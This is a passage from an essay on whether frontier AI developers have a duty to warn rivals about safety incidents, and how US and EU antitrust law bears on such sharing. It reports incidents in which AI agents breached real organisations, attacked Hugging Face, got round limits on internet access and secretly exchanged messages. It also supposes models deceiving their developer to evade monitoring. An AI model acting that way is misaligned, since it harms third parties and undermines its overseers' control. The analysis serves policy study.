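Anthropic's disclosure appears in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and Fortune covered the report's release in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The other dates come from The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) and the Press Trust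 of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). "By" marks the latest date on which the company can have found out, though it may have known much earlier.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anadolu Agency |
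| An OpenAI model breaches an Australian government health site | June | By September | September, when OpenAI wrote to the government | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August | OpenAI; Fortune |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | Associated Press |
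| An OpenAI agent gets round limits on internet access during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Press Trust of India |

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

These dates show when the public or the people affected found out, not when rivals did. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose exchanges are confidential. Either could have warned the other in May, through the Forum or by phone, without outsiders knowing.

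Suppose Anthropic noticed its first case in April and said nothing to OpenAI. A warning in early May would have given OpenAI two months, before its test agents attacked Hugging Face, to check whether they could reach real systems. The warning could have been one sentence long. It would have revealed no training method and given an attacker very little, so almost any of the views described above would imply that Anthropic had a duty to send it.

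The public dates show only that Anthropic knew by 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack. If it found out in late July, it could not have warned OpenAI in time, so it had no duty to, because no one can have a duty to do the impossible. It would still be an open question whether Anthropic should have examined its test records sooner. The same reasoning applies to B while it blames its own software.

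Sharing between companies does little good when a company doesn't notice its own near misses, and OpenAI may have missed an early warning of this kind. One of its models breached the Australian site in June, several weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the breach at the time, they might have prevented the attack without help from any rival.

Knowing about a danger does not always prevent it. By 20 September, OpenAI had known about its agents' attack on Hugging Face for two months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of their incidents, yet one of OpenAI's agents still got round limits on internet access. A private warning from Anthropic that week would probably have added nothing. Sharing could most plausibly have helped earlier, between April and July, when each company may have thought its own tests were safely closed and had no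 public example to the contrary.

In the attack on Hugging Face, two companies each held half of the information, as A and B did. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The order of events suggests that the announcement prompted OpenAI to investigate, although it might have found out anyway. If the announcement did prompt OpenAI, open publication worked even though Hugging Face did not know whom it needed to reach.

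Disclosure went worse in Australia, where OpenAI told the government in September about a breach in June, using a general email address that staff check once a day. Using that address probably delayed the report by a day at most, so the earlier months matter far more, unless OpenAI found out only in September. The government called the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), and now plans to require companies to report incidents quickly.

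Both victims, Hugging Face and an Australian ministry, were outside the Forum, and the agreement gave OpenAI and Anthropic no way to warn them. The agreement may have allowed the two companies to warn each other, but this depends on how its three categories are read. A model that breaks into a real system shows hacking ability and autonomy, which are capabilities of concern. But a carelessly set up test is a fault in the company's own procedures, and a narrow reading might leave it out.

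Companies also have more to fear from disclosing a breach than A has from disclosing bad scores. The Frontier Model Forum observes that sharing quickly loses its value when companies expect it to bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It adds that companies will share less if telling a rival also obliges them to tell a regulator. A company whose model has broken into someone's computers could face all of these.

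An official review of the Australian incident recommends exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government has accepted the recommendations, but Piper Alderman notes that its announcement of the new rules doesn't address limits on how officials may use companies' reports. Without such limits, a company's lawyers have some reason to advise against reporting a near miss. They have much less reason to object to a general warning. Anthropic or OpenAI could have told all its rivals to check their test environments without saying what had happened in its own.

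### Who was able to share, and who began

The six Forum members can hardly claim to be unable to share findings in the agreement's three categories. They have a secure channel, people who read what arrives and, by the Forum's account, a year of practice. The only one of Schwenkenbecher's conditions left to meet is that the recipient understands what a warning is about, which the sender can usually ensure. The 2025 evaluation and the 2026 talks suggest that at least three of the members can also cooperate on harder tasks when they want to.

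A Forum member and SpaceX or Nvidia are only slightly less able to act together than two Forum members are. Their executives attend the same meetings, and one of them could propose an exchange tomorrow. But they have no agreement, and the Forum's members needed 20 months to produce theirs. They therefore have reason to start with something smaller, such as the notices about published findings that the Forum arranged before its agreement existed.

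There is less on record about Chinese developers, but they can at least read what others publish. On 26 August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which found that the supposedly isolated agents in the Hugging Face case had been exchanging messages. Any developer that runs many agents at once could use that finding to check its own. Publishing is one-way, so it can't combine information that two companies each keep secret, but a company like B can learn from it that there is something to look for.

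Most of the preliminary steps so far have come from companies that already knew one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and three of them began the July 2026 talks. Nvidia's Alliance is an exception because it brought in many companies from outside the Forum, though four of the largest developers have not yet joined. Most steps from insiders towards outsiders are still only plans.

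On the individual view, the members have the stronger duty to change this, because they know which warnings are in circulation and who isn't receiving them. Without admitting anyone new to the agreement, the Forum could publish an address that someone monitors day and night, invite any developer to send concerns there, and ask each developer to name a contact for urgent warnings. Outsiders such as SpaceX, Mistral or DeepSeek could also post such an address on their own websites without waiting for an invitation, so that a rival with something to report would have a better place to send it than a general inbox.

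## Whether antitrust law leaves room for contact

A developer's lawyers may be wary of giving rivals an address to write to, because antitrust law makes some contact between competitors risky. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they hear no justification for them.

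Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company that makes a decision by itself does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals later make the same decision.

### Sharing a finding and agreeing to wait

Once A and B have compared their findings, their engineers might well want to promise each other not to start training their larger models until they have tested the repair. That promise would be far riskier under antitrust law than comparing findings, because it would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

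| What A and B do | Do they have an agreement? | Risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A postpones its own training | No | Little or none |
| A sends B a description of the fault | Not from the message alone | Low, if A leaves out its commercial plans |
| They exchange findings and promise to use them only for safety | Yes | Fairly low, under the rule of reason |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can order pauses | Perhaps, through the auditor | Uncertain |
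| They promise each other to postpone training | Yes | High, since a court might condemn it per se |

The entries on pauses follow Felstead, who assesses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead points out that the features that would make such a pause hold, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, would also prove that an agreement exists.

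A good safety reason might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, suits by state governments, and treble damages (three times the plaintiff's loss).

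The engineers' case has less bearing on A's page because the engineers were restricting competition directly, whereas a description of a fault leaves both companies free to train, price and release whatever they like. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, took a similar view of cyber threats in 2014. They said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they distinguished such information from information about prices, costs, customers and strategic plans.

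Mondaq treats sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports as safer under antitrust law than sharing model capabilities, training investment or release dates. A's page falls mostly in the safer category. A warning that a model has become good at hacking is harder to classify because it concerns a capability.

A conversation about safety can also turn to the developers' plans. If A and B discuss the fault on the phone and both then postpone their training, a court might infer that they agreed to the delay. They can reduce this risk by not discussing release dates or training schedules, and by each deciding separately what to do and recording why.

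### Companies without guidelines

For years, American companies could consult official guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones", which were kinds of collaboration that antitrust agencies would not normally challenge. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses without guidance.

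The agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but by July they had issued nothing. In September the Justice Department was reportedly still considering new guidance.

In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was monitoring information sharing among AI companies. Asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models, he declined to discuss that case but said he was open to "creative solutions".

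A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department would respond to a planned arrangement. A favourable letter would greatly reassure A about the department's response, but it would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs. It might also arrive too late to help with training that starts in May.

### The proposed exemption

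The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill the two US senators introduced on 23 July, would offer a more secure solution by exempting two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or help concerning listed AI risks, in good faith and only for security purposes. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI without the Justice Department's permission, provided they first gave it written notice of the risk and their plans.

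B's missing logs fit the exemption well, because one of the listed risks is that an AI, including during training, substantially reduces a developer's ability to monitor it. A's bad scores are a less obvious fit, since A knows of no harm from them.

The bill's "exclusive purpose" test might be a bigger difficulty. Only an insubstantial part of what the companies do may serve another purpose, and a recipient needs internal controls to limit other uses of what it learns. But the repair that A and B need would probably make their products better as well as safer. The companies would also have to prove that they met the test. If someone sued, they would have a much better defence than they have now, but they could still spend a long time in court.

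*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), a June proposal from the House of Representatives, offered less protection than the senators' bill. Companies would lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were not acting in good faith. Under the senators' bill, the Attorney General could stop an otherwise exempt exchange by showing a court that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall.

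Schiff and Banks first tried to add their proposal to the Senate's annual defence bill. Their amendment of 13 July was left "on the table", where senators could take it up later (it appears after an unrelated tribute in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801*, 2026). The next day, a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable relayed a similar Bloomberg report, which was based on one source.

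The exemption had secured a place in a draft, but it had not taken effect through the defence bill by 1 December. Lawmakers were still circulating language for the final bill on that date, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The stand-alone bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

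### Who wants a waiver, and for what

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to disagree about whether they needed an antitrust waiver. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for one that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the companies needed no waiver for the safety talks they were already holding.

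Both could be right, because they may have had different activities in mind. Asianet Newsable's account suggests that the talks were about cooperating on safety, not a broader agreement to slow down. On Felstead's analysis, companies have good reason to want legal protection before discussing joint limits on development, but much less reason before comparing failed safeguards.

The administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption. In mid-September, Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep competitors out. On 7 October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is a much larger request than permission to exchange warnings.

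Officials were more relaxed about the narrower question. Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division by September, suggested that existing law could allow coordination on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

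Critics also fear that safety cooperation could turn into a cartel. aicentral observes that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass it. It also points out that large companies own parts of one another. For example, Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies were among those who worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

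This criticism is strongest against common standards and agreed delays, which can keep a newcomer's product off the market. It is weak against public warnings, but it does apply to warnings that circulate only among a few large companies, because smaller rivals then have to discover the same faults themselves. Anyone worried about cartels or accidents should want these warnings to reach outsiders, as long as the details would not help attackers.

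### The law on sharing cyber threats

Congress has already passed an exemption of this kind for computer security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption among its protections. The law could plausibly cover a warning about someone trying to break into a developer's systems. It probably doesn't cover A's bad scores, which involve no attack or security flaw.

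The law was originally set to last ten years, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. It lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. In September, Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, was holding up a long-term renewal because he wanted it to address concerns about free speech.

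The law's latest extension ran to 11 December 2026. The House version of the defence bill would renew the law through 2035, and MeriTalk (2026) reported in November that 35 business associations had asked Congress to keep that provision. The bill's final text was still unsettled on 1 December, so the law would lapse unless Congress finished the bill in time or passed another short extension.

In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for companies and government agencies to find and repair software vulnerabilities together. Industry groups told Congress that the programme also relies on the 2015 law's protections and would be at risk without them.

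### European competition law

The European Union's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is stricter than Section 1 in that it covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. A company can take part in a concerted practice by sending a competitor commercially sensitive information, even if it gets nothing back, and a competitor that accepts the information without objecting can be liable too. If A's message to B mentioned when A's next model was due, the message could breach Article 101 even if B never replied.

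Article 101 is also more flexible in that it lets companies defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. If an exchange about a training fault restricted competition at all, it would have a good chance of meeting these conditions. An agreed pause would be less likely to meet them, but European law would still let the companies make the argument.

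### Whether regulators can carry the warning

Developers could avoid much of the legal risk if a regulator collected their findings and warned other developers. Existing reporting laws don't require regulators to give such warnings. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and exempts the reports from public records requests.

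Neither law requires the authority to tell rival developers what it has learned. SB 53 does require a yearly public summary of incidents, starting in 2027, with the details combined and made anonymous. B might learn from it that monitoring had failed somewhere, but perhaps a year too late to help.

The reports would also miss A and B's problem. Under SB 53, it is an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. B's models might be doing that, but B thinks its software is broken, so it would not report an incident. A has only some unreliable scores, which don't give it an incident to report either. Even a regulator that forwarded every report it received would therefore have nothing from A or B to pass on.

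Congress has considered proposals that would increase incident reporting. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance. Senator Mark Warner's bill, described in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), would create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. A voluntary system could suit A better than a mandatory one if it accepted reports of doubts and near misses.

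Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to warn one another. Felstead points out that a company that pauses because a statute orders it to is not conspiring with anyone. The same would be true of a company that sends a legally required warning.

### Whether legal risk removes an ability

If A's lawyers say that the company "can't" call B, they probably mean that calling might be expensive. A is still able to call by Lawford-Smith's test, which is whether an agent would be likely to succeed if it tried, because someone at B would answer. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore doesn't excuse A, and the possible expense is better treated as something for A to weigh against the harm an accident could do. Wringe treated the far greater danger facing the German soldiers in the same way.

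There is a little evidence that companies keep sharing when they lose legal protection. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that when the 2015 law lapsed in October 2025, the effect on sharing "appears to have been limited". If companies had needed legal protection to share, the sharing should have stopped. But the lapse was brief, companies had reason to expect a renewal, and many had been sharing for years. The lapse is weaker evidence about rivals that have never been in contact, because their lawyers would have to approve something new.

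In the common-danger game, where each company needs both halves of the information, an expected legal loss can make sharing less attractive without making it impossible. Suppose an exchange brings each company an expected legal loss of 2, but a company that sends its page and gets nothing back has no legal loss, because there is no agreement. Each company then gets 3 from an exchange instead of 5, and the chance that B will share must be 1/4, rather than 1/6, for sharing to be in A's own interest. If the legal loss were 4, that chance would have to be 1/2. At 5 or more, sharing would never be in A's own interest, however much it trusted B. A could still share, and would still have to consider the people an accident might hurt.

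On Albertzart's account, however, B is unwilling if its lawyers forbid anyone to open the message. A then loses its ability to share with B, though it can still publish the information.

The law plausibly gives A a moral reason to comply, but the strength of that reason varies. If a court ordered A not to send its page, A would have a serious reason to obey and to ask a government body to warn B instead. A lawyer's doubt about whether sending the page is legal, when no court has decided the question, is a much weaker reason, especially if A has never asked the Justice Department for its view. It seems too strong to say that a company "can" do only what it can do lawfully, because any government could then abolish a moral duty by banning the act it requires.

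*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) quotes Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, as saying that companies which can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". But that excuse was already weak for simple warnings. The 2014 statement and the remarks of Woodward and Kanter all suggest that American enforcers have little interest in punishing companies for such warnings, although a private plaintiff might still sue.

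### Steps that remain open

A can do several useful things without an agreement with a competitor. It can publish its page, publish an address for safety warnings, and give its page to a government institute with a request to question other developers. It can also accept Woodward's offer of a meeting. None of these steps should break American or European competition law on any reasonable reading, provided A leaves out prices, customers, release dates and hints about what it would like its rivals to do. A could still be sued, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that there was an agreement.

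A private message to B is nearly as safe if A only describes the fault and asks whether B has seen anything similar. B's reply, and any promise about how each will use the other's findings, could create an agreement. In the United States, the companies would then need to rely on the rule of reason. It would be sensible to have a lawyer approve a short list of permitted topics before the call, which A can arrange before it has anything urgent to report.
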